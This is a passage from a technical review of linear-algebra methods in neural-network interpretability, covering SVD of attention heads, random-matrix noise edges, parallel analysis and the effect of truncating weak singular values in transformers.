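This bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.11. With the 24,576 directions of an SAE as a stand-in for GPT-2's features, the estimated ε is between 10 and 55, depending on the layer, so the theorem gives no guarantee for GPT-2.

They also distorted the features of the toy model by similar amounts and found a mean cosine similarity above 0.75. This is only a modest match, since a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees, and in 10 dimensions even a random direction has a cosine of about 0.6 with the nearest of ten perpendicular axes. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X improved the match considerably, but this requires knowing the features' covariance.

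The relevant features also move to right angles, which is a separate effect. The researchers attribute this to interference. To reconstruct feature i, the model computes wᵢᵀr, which also includes a contribution from every feature that overlaps with wᵢ. They proved that, with a penalty on the squared overlap between two features, the best solution makes the features perpendicular, provided that perpendicular features can also produce the best possible attention. This follows almost directly from the penalty and doesn't explain why the irrelevant features stay in opposite pairs.

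This is probably because the two tasks allow different kinds of overlap between features. ReLU can remove the negative contribution from an opposite feature, so two opposites can share a dimension with little reconstruction error. An attention score has no such step, so the opposite of a relevant feature would distort the score if the two shared a dimension. The model therefore does better if the features that share dimensions are the ones the head doesn't use.

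### Sparse attention decomposition in real models

Researchers don't have a list of the true features of GPT-2, so they can't measure alignment directly. They can test one of its consequences. The SVD splits an attention score into one term per mode:

rᵀΩs = Σ (rᵀuₖ) σₖ (vₖᵀs)

If a head responds to a few features and each matches a singular vector, only a few terms should be large. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found this pattern in GPT-2 Small. For sentences where the model must choose between two names, they discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. Results were similar on excerpts of ordinary text.

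The number of modes a head used varied with its function. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one. A head that detects repeated tokens used many, as one would expect, since checking whether two tokens are identical requires comparing them in every dimension. Such a head has no small set of features for its singular vectors to match.

The later study by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella decomposed relative attention, a measure from *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Relative attention is the score of one key token minus the average score of the others, a sensible measure because softmax depends only on differences between scores. They counted the fewest modes whose terms add up to at least the full value. Over 128 prompts about names, the count was small for most heads in GPT-2. In Pythia-160M, they followed 12 heads through 130 training checkpoints,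 using a single prompt. The count fell during training and was typically between one and four.

These counts are weak evidence on their own, because positive and negative terms cancel. If 64 random numbers centred on zero have a positive sum, the largest three or four are typically enough to reach it. A better measure is

S = (average of |cₖ|)² / (average of cₖ²)

where cₖ is the contribution of mode k. S is 1 if all n contributions are the same size and m/n if m of them are equal and the rest are zero. In Pythia, S fell during training, much as it did in the toy model. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the fall disappeared. The largest contributions also often came from the modes with the smallest singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the sparsity.

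The rotation produces a different matrix, however, so it doesn't show how the SVD compares with other ways of writing the original matrix as a sum of 64 rank-one terms. One could get such alternatives by rotating the head's 64 internal coordinates in the same way for the queries and the keys, which would change the terms but leave every attention score the same. The case for the singular vectors would be stronger if they gave sparser terms than these alternatives.

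Sparsity also doesn't imply that each singular vector matches one feature. Suppose a head responds to two pairs of features, with Ω = f₁g₁ᵀ + f₂g₂ᵀ, where f₁ and f₂ are 60 degrees apart, as are g₁ and g₂. When the first pair is present, the score is 1.25, and the leading mode contributes 1.125 of it, or 90%. The same mode contributes the same amount when the second pair is present. The decomposition is very sparse in both cases, but the leading singular vectors point halfway between the features.

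Franco and Crovella expected nearly perpendicular features to need a few singular vectors each, rather than match them one to one. The small subspaces that a head uses may therefore be more meaningful than the individual vectors. In one head that copies names, the size of a token's component in such a subspace cleanly separated names from other words. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that signals built from QK singular vectors can often be described briefly in ordinary language.

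Several heads may also share a feature, and the SVD of any one head then shows only part of it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this problem attention superposition in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, and they address it by training a sparse replacement for the whole attention layer. The toy model has only one head, so it can't address this problem.

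### An exact case: deep linear networks

Theory predicts the modes exactly in a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network that learns the properties of items such as a canary or an oak. The network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, where x identifies the item and ŷ contains its predicted properties.

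Let Σ_yx be the average of yxᵀ over the training examples, which records how strongly each property goes with each item. Its SVD is a sum of modes sₖuₖvₖᵀ. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the weights start out very small, then at any time t during training

W₂W₁ = Σ aₖ(t)uₖvₖᵀ

The singular vectors of the whole network are those of the data, and only the strengths aₖ change. Each strength stays close to its small starting value a₀, then rises quickly and levels off at sₖ:

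aₖ(t) = sₖe^(2sₖt/τ) / (e^(2sₖt/τ) − 1 + sₖ/a₀)

where τ depends on the learning rate. Learning a mode takes a time of about (τ/sₖ) ln(sₖ/a₀), so the network learns the strongest modes first. With a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 takes about 2.7τ and a mode of strength 1 about 6.9τ. In a network with a single layer of weights, the factor 1/sₖ is missing and all modes develop at nearly the same time.

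For example, suppose that a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The animals also move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying. The singular values are then proportional to √7, √3, 1 and 1. The first mode is common to all four items, and the second contrasts animals with plants. The third separates the canary from the salmon, and the fourth separates the oak from the rose. Because the last two modes have equal singular values, a contrast between canary-and-oak and salmon-and-rose is an equally valid mode, although it matches no sensible category.

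The modes are contrasts between groups of items, so no single mode represents flying. The network's prediction that a salmon can fly is the sum of ¼ from the first mode, ¼ from the second and −½ from the mode that separates the two animals. During training, the prediction therefore rises to ½ before it falls to zero. Saxe and colleagues found the same temporary error in their network and compared it to false beliefs that children hold for a while, such as that worms have bones.

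The theory fixes the singular vectors of the product W₂W₁, but it determines the hidden-layer values only up to a rotation. The comparison with attention heads is reasonable because the QK matrix is also a product of two weight matrices. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) derives a similar result for simplified attention without softmax. If the query and key matrices start out diagonal in the eigenvectors of the training tasks' covariance, they stay that way throughout training, but ordinary networks don't start this way. The original solution also requires a squared-error loss, as *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes, while language models normally use cross-entropy.

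### From linear networks to word embeddings

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, extended this theory to real text. Word2vec is an older method that learns one vector per word from the words that occur near it. They replaced its loss with a polynomial approximation and weighted the word pairs so that training minimises

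‖WWᵀ − M‖², with Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The rows of W are the word vectors, Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which words i and j occur together. M is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance. Because the loss is a squared error and W has limited rank, the optimal W captures the top eigenvectors of M, by the Eckart–Young theorem. Starting from very small weights, the model learns these eigenvectors one at a time, strongest first. This result requires no assumptions about the data distribution, although the argument for random starting weights isn't fully rigorous.

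The approximation works well in practice. After training on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200 dimensions, the simplified model solved 65.1% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Computing the eigenvectors of M directly, with no training, gave 66.3%. The leading components also had similar themes in both models. The words closest to the first three were about people's names, government and geography. Some later components also had themes, such as warfare, but by the hundredth component the closest words had no obvious theme.

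Even here, the concepts that interest researchers often span several components. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", or between those for two forms of a verb, is spread mainly over a handful of the leading components, rather than lying along one component or in a random direction. Such a direction is easier to find by subtracting the vectors of paired words than by reading the components one by one.

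### Conditions for a match

A singular vector should match a feature if the matrix handles no more features than its rank, the features' strengths differ clearly, the features are close to perpendicular to one another and to anything else present, and the computation is close to linear. Researchers can check whether the strengths differ by looking for gaps between the singular values. In the toy experiments, the researchers ensured this by giving every pair a different target strength. In GPT-2, many singular values are close together, so the SVD can often identify only a subspace.

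The singular vectors of attention heads are better candidates for features the network uses than those of MLPs. Before the softmax, an attention score is linear in each of its two tokens, apart from normalisation and the encoding of position. In an MLP, the nonlinear function gives the neurons' own axes a special role that the SVD of the weights ignores.

The number of features a head uses and the angles between them are much harder to establish. A GPT-2 head of rank 64 may respond to 64 or more features, and estimates of the angles are reliable only if another method, such as an SAE, has already found the right features.

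## How can signal be told from noise in the spectrum?

Every matrix has an SVD, and even in a matrix of random numbers some modes will be stronger than others. Before interpreting a network's strongest modes, a researcher needs to know how strong the modes would be without any structure. Random matrix theory gives exact answers for simple kinds of noise, but trained networks only partly fit its assumptions.

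### What noise means in a network

Activations have no measurement error, so what counts as noise in them depends partly on the research question. Noise can include accidents of which texts were chosen, as well as irrelevant context, such as a sentence's topic when a researcher is studying its grammar. The variation in topic is real, and it would be the signal in a study of topics.

Training starts from random weight matrices and changes them. Whatever remains of the initial values is noise in the sense that another seed would have produced something different. The network may still use it, because the other layers learned alongside it and could adapt to it. The network may therefore need a mode that looks random.

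### The singular values of pure noise

Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, where n is at least m, and fill it with independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between

s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m)

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967. In the form that Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, apply to transformers, the density of singular values between these two edges is

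P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πs²mν)

where ν₋ and ν₊ are the lower and upper edges. The upper one is the noise edge. The exact distribution of the entries matters little, as long as extreme values are rare enough.

For example, an MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small measures 768 by 3,072. If its entries are random with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice for initial weights, each row has a length of about 0.02 × √3072 = 1.109. If the rows were exactly perpendicular, all 768 singular values would equal 1.109. But random rows overlap slightly, and the many small overlaps together spread the singular values from 0.554 to 1.663. The strongest mode is therefore three times as strong as the weakest, although the matrix contains no structure.

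### When a real mode becomes visible

Suppose we add a single mode θuvᵀ to this noise, where u and v are unit vectors and θ is the strength of the mode. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that the mode produces a singular value above the noise edge only if θ exceeds

s(mn)^(1/4)

which is 0.784 in the example. Above this threshold, the observed singular value is

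√((θ² + s²m)(θ² + s²n)) / θ

The noise also tilts the singular vectors. The squared overlap (the squared cosine of the angle) between the estimated and true vectors is

1 − s²m(θ² + s²n) / (θ²(θ² + s²m)) for u, which has m entries, and

1 − s²n(θ² + s²m) / (θ²(θ² + s²n)) for v, which has n entries.

The formulas give these values for modes of different strengths in the 768 by 3,072 matrix:

| True strength | Observed singular value | Squared overlap for u (768 entries) | Squared overlap for v (3,072 entries) |
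|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.66, the noise edge | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.68 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 1.2 | 1.80 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 2.0 | 2.37 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 4.0 | 4.19 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A singular value above the edge shows that the matrix contains something besides noise, but not that its singular vectors are accurate. For example, a mode with a true strength of 1.2 has an observed singular value of 1.80, which is clearly detectable but 50% too high. Its estimated vectors are also about 35 and 48 degrees away from the true ones. They are still far closer than a random direction, which in 3,072 dimensions has an expected squared overlap of 1/3072 with the true vector. Their top tokens might therefore reveal the right theme, mixed with unrelated words.

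A mode of strength 0.7 does not show up among the leading modes. Someone who already knew u and v could still detect it easily, because uᵀMv would equal 0.7 plus a random error with a standard deviation of only 0.02. The SVD, however, searches all possible directions, some of which will fit the noise well by chance. This is one reason methods that use labelled examples can find a concept that PCA misses.

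### Where to put the cutoff

A scree plot shows the singular values in descending order, and the analyst looks for an "elbow" where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, point out that when the data contain a few modes plus uniform noise, the elbow lies at about the noise edge. In practice, choosing the elbow is subjective, and many spectra have no clear one.

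Keeping a fixed share of the variance does not test for noise. In a purely random 768 by 3,072 matrix, a rule that keeps 70% of the sum of squared singular values would keep nearly half the modes.

Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, compares the data with artificial data that have no correlations. In the popular version by Buja and Eyuboglu, the analyst shuffles the entries within each column of the centred matrix independently, computes the singular values, and repeats this several times. The first component counts as real if its singular value exceeds a chosen percentile of the largest singular values from the shuffled matrices. The analyst then compares the second singular value with the second-largest shuffled values in the same way, and continues until a component falls short.

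The method works because shuffling leaves independent noise statistically unchanged but breaks up any pattern that several columns share. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proved that the method selects the components clearly above the noise if the number of columns is large compared with the number of rows and each component involves more than a few columns.

Language model activations can violate both conditions. Suppose that massive activations in two coordinates cause PC1 to hold 97% of the variance, split 60 to 40 between those coordinates. With far more tokens than dimensions, shuffling makes the columns almost uncorrelated, so the components of the shuffled table are nearly the coordinates themselves. The real PC2, which holds at most 3% of the variance, is then compared with a coordinate that holds about 39%, so parallel analysis would keep only PC1,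 whatever else the data contained. The result also depends on the axes, since rotating the residual stream changes the shuffled singular values but not the real ones.

Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, call this effect shadowing. To counter it, they subtract each component that passes the threshold and calculate a new threshold from the remainder, much as Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training their SAEs. They also replaced the random shuffles with a formula for the noise edge. On genetic data from the Human Genome Diversity Project, they believe that standard parallel analysis and two of their own versions kept too many components. A stricter version, which keeps a component only if subtracting it improves the estimate, seemed more accurate but conservative. The problem is not fully solved, since *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed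 and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large components.

Gavish and Donoho ask which modes to keep in order to reconstruct the underlying matrix with the smallest squared error. For a few modes hidden in uniform noise, the best cutoff for an n by n matrix is

(4/√3)s√n ≈ 2.309s√n

about 15% above the noise edge of 2s√n. For the 768 by 3,072 matrix, the cutoff is 1.758s√n, or about 1.95, so the rule discards the mode that appeared at 1.80 even though it is real.

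The reason is that its vectors are too inaccurate. Leaving the mode out produces a squared error of 1.2² = 1.44. Keeping it as observed produces an error of

1.80² + 1.2² − 2 × 1.80 × 1.2 × √(0.67 × 0.44) ≈ 2.3

Shrinking the mode's singular value to about 0.65 would reduce the error to about 1.0, which is lower than the error from either keeping the mode unchanged or removing it. Without shrinkage, a mode in this matrix is worth keeping only if its true strength is above about 1.44, nearly twice the detection threshold. This cutoff is therefore suitable for cleaning up a matrix, but too strict for finding out whether a mode exists.

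If s is unknown, Gavish and Donoho estimate it from the median singular value, which makes the cutoff 2.858 times the median for a square matrix. This assumes that noise determines the median. If training has changed most of the spectrum, the median also reflects learned structure.

### Why activations don't fit the theory

With enough independent data, comparing PCs with sampling noise is no longer a useful test. For a million independent tokens in 768 dimensions, the singular values of pure noise all lie within 3% of their midpoint. Any direction with more than about 2.8% extra variance would be detectable, so almost every PC of a trained network could pass the test. Passing would show that the variation is not an accident of the sample, but not that it matters for how the network works.

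But tokens from the same text are not independent. In the extreme case where tokens come in groups of k identical vectors, N tokens contain only N/k separate observations, and the upper edge of the noise spectrum for d dimensions rises from s(√N + √d) to s(√N + √(kd)). With a million tokens, 768 dimensions and groups of 100, noise alone can produce singular values 28% above the midpoint, s√N. Adding tokens from the same passages therefore helps less than adding new passages.

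A vocabulary of limited size causes a related problem. Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, analyses a model in which each word has a fixed vector, made up of a shared signal direction and random noise. Seeing a word again doesn't average out its noise, because the vector is the same each time. Even with unlimited text, PCA can find the signal only if its variance, relative to the noise variance in a single direction, exceeds

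δ + √δ

where δ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of words. With limited text, the signal also has to pass a second threshold that depends on the number of samples. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so δ is about 0.015 and the threshold for unlimited text is about 0.14. Seddik's model uses all words of a class equally often. In real text a few words make up much of the total, so the effective vocabulary is smaller and the threshold is probably higher.

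The coordinates of an activation vector also have unequal variances. Suppose that the coordinates are independent and one in ten has three times the standard deviation of the others. With many samples, the singular values are proportional to the standard deviations, 3 and 1, while a noise edge based on the average variance would be at about 1.34. A tenth of the modes would count as signal even though the data contain no correlations.

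Single-cell gene expression data have the same problem, but the way they are measured suggests a solution. The experiment counts RNA molecules in each cell, and a Poisson count with mean μ has variance μ, so noise is larger for more active genes. If the expected count is roughly a factor rᵢ for the cell times a factor cⱼ for the gene, dividing each entry by √(rᵢcⱼ) gives all entries about the same variance. The Marchenko–Pastur edge then applies to the rescaled table, at least if counting is the main source of noise. Activations are not counts, so there is no comparable rule for how much a coordinate would vary without a signal.

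### Why weights don't fit it either

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes a single matrix with independent entries, whereas QK and OV matrices are products. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026) show in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* that the matrix of attention shares also departs from the law, contrary to earlier belief. They explain in their slides that the scores come from a product of two random matrices, so the score matrix's entries depend on each other, which pushes the upper edge of the spectrum outwards.

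The noise edge for a matrix of independent random entries is far too low for a single attention head, whose QK matrix is the product of two smaller matrices. In GPT-2 Small, a head's query and key matrices are 64 by 768. If both contain random numbers with standard deviation s, the entries of the 768 by 768 QK matrix have a standard deviation of 8s². Independent entries of that size would give a noise edge of about 443s². But the QK matrix has only 64 nonzero singular values, and their squares must add up to the sum of its squared entries. A typical singular value is therefore 768s², and even the smallest is expected to be about 470s², so all 64 modes of an untrained head would be classed as signal. A suitable baseline is the product of two random matrices with the same shapes as the query and key matrices.

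Training also changes the shape of the whole spectrum. Martin and Mahoney reported in 2021 that well-trained networks often have heavy-tailed spectra, in which the number of large singular values falls off gradually, with no clear boundary between a random bulk and a few outliers. For example, suppose the kth largest squared singular value is proportional to 1/k. Halving the cutoff on the squared values then doubles the number of modes above it, wherever the cutoff lies, so nothing in the spectrum favors one cutoff over another. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* also describes a deformed bulk, along with isolated outliers, in the spectrum of trained attention weights.

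The formulas for a planted mode also assume that the noise is independent of the signal. In a network, the gradients depend on the initial weights, so the learned changes do too.

### Outliers in trained transformers

The theory can still help describe where a matrix has changed. Staats and colleagues compared the weights of BERT (an older Google model), Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Query matrices had many singular values above the noise edge. Attention output matrices were much closer to the random prediction, and those examined in a middle layer of Pythia and Llama had no significant outliers.

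They then compared the right singular vectors of each matrix with the PCs of its inputs. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, singular vectors whose singular values lay outside the random range often had a cosine above 0.5 with some input PC, while the others had much lower cosines. A random vector's best match among 768 PCs would have a cosine of about 0.1. Some agreement is expected, since each gradient update to a weight matrix is built from the layer's inputs. The comparison therefore shows which modes were shaped by training, not which ones are features.

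Some of the aligned vectors had singular values below the lower edge, possibly because the matrix has learned to suppress directions in which its inputs vary a lot. In Pythia, vectors with large singular values began to align within the first 1,000 updates, but those with the smallest singular values began only late in training. A rule that keeps only modes above the upper edge would discard these late-aligning vectors.

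*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to the attention matrices of 11 models and reports that query matrices usually have the most outliers. In LLaMA-2-7B, on average 1,519 of the 4,096 modes in a query matrix were outliers, and these held 88% of the sum of squares. Setting all the outliers in Mistral-7B to zero reduced its scores on three benchmarks to near chance.

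These counts are weaker evidence of learned structure than they seem, because the cutoff is probably too low. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square matrix, the standard formula for the edge then puts the cutoff at twice the median squared singular value, but the true edge in pure noise is about 6.1 times the median. They call the threshold approximate and say the exact median differs slightly from their formula, but for square matrices their variance estimate is too small by a factor of about three.

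About 31% of the modes of a random square matrix would pass this cutoff, and they would hold 72% of the sum of squares. In the study's square matrices, 33% to 39% of the modes were outliers, and they held 79% to 94% of the sum of squares. The trained matrices differ from random ones, but most of their "outliers" are modes that a random matrix would also have. This would also explain why the study found 1,490 outliers in the average attention output matrix of LLaMA-3-8B, while Staats and colleagues found such matrices close to random in a closely related model.

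The study also found 6 to 27 times fewer outliers in the value matrices of models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values. But these matrices are also smaller. In LLaMA-3-8B, 219 of a value matrix's 1,024 modes were outliers (21%), compared with 34% in LLaMA-2-7B. The same cutoff would flag only about 13% of the modes in a random matrix of the LLaMA-3-8B shape, so the lower count isn't evidence that these value matrices contain less structure.

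The evidence on individual weights does not depend on the cutoff. In the query matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, 883,337 entries were more than four standard deviations from zero, whereas a normal distribution would produce about 34,000. (The paper's separate table of such entries seems to list counts of outlying singular values instead, since its totals match those counts.) Large weights also clustered in particular rows and columns. In LLaMA-2-7B, the attention output matrices of all 32 layers had unusually large weights for the same residual-stream dimension. Entries with such unequal variances violate the assumptions behind the simple noise edge.

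Researchers can check a cutoff by shuffling all the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps their values but removes any pattern, and counting how many modes still pass. Dewage and colleagues suggest shuffled and untrained matrices as future controls for the patterns in individual weights. The same controls would show how many outlying modes to expect from noise. For models such as Pythia, whose developers published the initial weights, researchers can also compare each trained matrix with the exact random values it started from.

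## Can the weak components be discarded?

Removing the weakest modes from a language model's weight matrices led models to answer more questions correctly in one study and to lose much of their ability in another. Differences in procedure explain part of the disagreement, but the size of a singular value also does not reliably predict whether removing its mode will harm the model.

### Two conflicting results

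In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) kept only the strongest modes of a single weight matrix and left the rest of the model unchanged. They called this LASER (layer-selective rank reduction). They tried different matrices, layers and numbers of modes on 20% of a data set, picked the most accurate combination, and tested it on the other 80%.

On CounterFact, a collection of facts such as people's mother tongues, LASER raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 13.1% to 24.0%. Most of the other gains were smaller. Llama 2 7B went from 35.6% to 37.6% on the same test, and GPT-J's score on HotPotQA, which requires longer answers, barely changed. The method worked best on MLP matrices in later layers, while truncating early ones hurt performance. The researchers searched for the best setting, so their results don't show that a typical truncation helps.

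Before truncation, GPT-J often answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak modes of the matrix, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that the weak modes hold competing answers, which combine with the answer from the strong modes to produce a generic word. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) places more emphasis on the generic words themselves, arguing that truncating the MLPs removes a bias towards them and lets the model infer the answer from the context.

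On both accounts, the weak modes have a function. Predicting "the" is often right in ordinary text, even though it counts as an error on CounterFact. Truncating an MLP input matrix also made GPT-J slightly worse on its own training data, raising its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 4.8 to 5.0.

In *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) found that weak modes can be essential. They fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT model to rate how similar two sentences are. They sorted each matrix's singular values into ten groups, from largest to smallest, and removed each group in turn from all layers at once. Removing the group with the smallest values did as much damage as removing the group with the second-largest.

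Storing r modes of an N by M matrix takes r(N + M) numbers, so truncation compresses a square matrix only if it discards more than half of the modes. When Hsu and colleagues kept a third of the modes in BERT's layers, its average score on seven language tasks fell from 84.1 to 42.9. Training the truncated model further raised the score to 80.1.

### Removing a tenth of the spectrum at a time

In a study first posted in October 2024, Staats and colleagues set out to reconcile the two results. Their group had earlier concluded in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) that learned information may be concentrated only in the largest singular values. In transformers, however, Staats and colleagues found signs of learning among both the largest and the smallest singular values.

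Staats and colleagues tested how much each part of the spectrum matters by removing a tenth of the singular values from one kind of matrix in every layer of Pythia-410M, then measuring perplexity on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth always did serious damage. For query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank as the removed singular values got smaller. For the two MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths. Attention output matrices were less sensitive overall.

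They attribute the difference to the shape of the matrices. The singular values of a square random matrix extend down to zero, so many directions start out with almost no effect. An MLP matrix is not square, and all its singular values start well above zero. Training can then weaken one direction relative to the others, so a small singular value in an MLP matrix is a result of learning.

A mode's output depends on the input as well as on its singular value. If inputs vary a lot along the weak modes' input singular vectors, removing those modes can change the layer's output more than removing stronger ones.

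Modes that look completely random may not be safe to remove either. In a separate experiment, Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, keeping the first two layers of one at their random starting values. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly random one 46%. After they removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers, the fully trained network still reached 50%, but the partly random one fell to random guessing. Its later layers had learned to rely on the exact random values in the first two. Comparing singular values with the noise edge cannot detect this dependence.

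### Does fine-tuning explain the conflict?

Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from all matrices except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Removing them before fine-tuning made no difference to accuracy beyond the variation between five seeds, but accuracy dropped sharply when they were removed afterwards.

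In an earlier version of their paper, Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. This would explain why Hsu's and Sharma's groups got conflicting results, since Hsu's group removed modes from a fine-tuned model and Sharma's group tested models without further fine-tuning. It would also mean that removing a chatbot's small singular values could undo its safety training. In the published version (NeurIPS 2025), they are more cautious, writing that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth of the singular values "can be" the third most influential part of the spectrum.

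For example, suppose a matrix has singular values of around 10 in its strong directions, and fine-tuning raises the value in a weak direction from 0.1 to 0.6. That direction is still among the weakest, so truncation would delete everything the model learned during fine-tuning.

But the BoolQ experiment changes both when the weak modes are removed and whether the model trains afterwards. Only a model that loses them before fine-tuning can repair the damage as it trains. The recovery from 42.9 to 80.1 in Hsu's experiment shows how much retraining can repair. To separate the two effects, one could fine-tune BERT, remove the smallest tenth, and then train it briefly again. If accuracy returned almost at once, the weak modes would not be the only place that could hold what the model had learned.

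Fine-tuning also can't be the whole explanation, because weak modes mattered in Pythia's MLPs without it. The two earlier studies also used different procedures. Sharma's group truncated one matrix, chosen because truncating it helped, while Hsu's group removed modes from every layer. Hsu's procedure would probably do more damage even without fine-tuning.

No published work seems to test the explanation on a recent large model. The study included Llama 3.1 8B in its comparison of spectra but removed singular values only from Pythia and BERT. An unreviewed personal project, *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, removed singular values from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The project reports that the smallest values were critical early in fine-tuning but became less important with longer training.

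Related work on newer models doesn't settle the question. Liu et al. (2025), in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, updated only the 5% of weights with the largest magnitude after a low-rank approximation, and got better results on reasoning tasks than with ordinary fine-tuning. Useful fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to depend on the weak modes. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (ICML 2026) reports that removing weak modes from three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters made them rely less on misleading shortcuts and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. But these were the weak modes of the change made by fine-tuning, not of the full weights. In the example above, the addition of 0.5 would be the strongest mode of that change, so this method would keep it.

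### Weak components that matter together

Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, studied small transformers that learned exact arithmetic. Each model had to add two numbers, multiply them, and add their squares, always taking the remainder after division by 97. The models had between 315,000 and 2.2 million parameters, and all averaged more than 97% accuracy on pairs of numbers not seen in training.

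Xu then subtracted the initial weights from the final ones and truncated this change in every matrix of the transformer layers. Keeping the top 50 modes of each matrix preserved about 88% of the squared norm but left accuracy at chance, which is about 1% with 97 possible answers. At 64 modes, the result depended on weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. Accuracy was between 67% and 87% with the weakest penalty but between 3% and 8% with the strongest, and the models trained with the strongest penalty needed about 80 to 100 modes before accuracy began to recover.

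Part of the explanation is that errors in different matrices compound. If a matrix loses 12% of its squared norm, the norm of the error is √0.12, or about 35%, of the original norm. For random inputs, the truncated matrix keeps 88% of the output's squared length on average. If 12 such matrices were applied in a chain, only 0.88¹², or about 22%, would remain. A transformer is less sensitive to truncation than this chain because the residual stream carries information past each layer, but its attention scores and nonlinear functions can also amplify errors.

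Weak modes can also add up within one matrix. Suppose the strong modes favour a wrong answer by 2 points, and each of 100 weak modes adds 0.03 points to the right one. The right answer then wins by 1 point. Removing any one weak mode reduces the lead to 0.97 and leaves the answer the same, but removing all 100 flips it. Ablating one mode at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters.

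These mechanisms don't prove that the weak modes in Xu's models hold specific information, because the models may not tolerate an error of 35% in every matrix, whatever its direction. A good control would add random errors of the same size to the full matrices. If these do just as much damage, the weak modes have no special role. The task also leaves little room for error, because only one of 97 answers is correct, whereas many next words in ordinary text are acceptable.

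Xu contrasts this failure with a PCA of the training run, which treats each saved copy of the whole model as one observation. Projecting the final change in weights onto the first two to six components was enough to recover 95% of the original accuracy. So few components can suffice because each has as many entries as the model has parameters. Even a single vector from the initial weights to the final ones would reproduce the model perfectly. The result is therefore better evidence about the path of training than about how far one can compress the trained model.

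### Variance and importance

The same problem arises with activations. Let zᵢ be an activation's coordinate on PC i, with variance λᵢ, and suppose that the output changes by gᵢ for each unit of zᵢ. Replacing zᵢ with its mean then changes the output by an average squared amount of

gᵢ²λᵢ

PCA ranks components by their variance λᵢ alone, which is the right order only if the output is about equally sensitive to all of them. A component with variance 100 and sensitivity 0.01 has an effect of 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, while one with variance 1 and sensitivity 1 has an effect of 1, a hundred times as large.

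Training can systematically produce such differences in variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024) found that easy features took up more of the variance than hard ones, even when the network used both equally. Features that were common in the data or came at certain positions in a sequence also took up a larger share.

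Lampinen and colleagues (*Representation biases*, 2025) attribute this partly to the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more of the representation. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the order of learning didn't fully explain it. Another reason may be that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways. For example, to detect that exactly one of two switches is on, it can detect whether at least one is on and subtract the case where both are, or it can use a separate detector for each switch being on alone. The second option spreads one feature over two directions, which could leave less variance in each. The paper also cites similar findings in larger models trained on more natural data.

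In gene expression data, weak components contained reproducible information about cancer type and sex, so low variance did not mean low relevance there either. But biologists had reasons independent of the decomposition to look for those properties. A researcher who finds only a network's easy features among its leading PCs may not know which hard features are missing.

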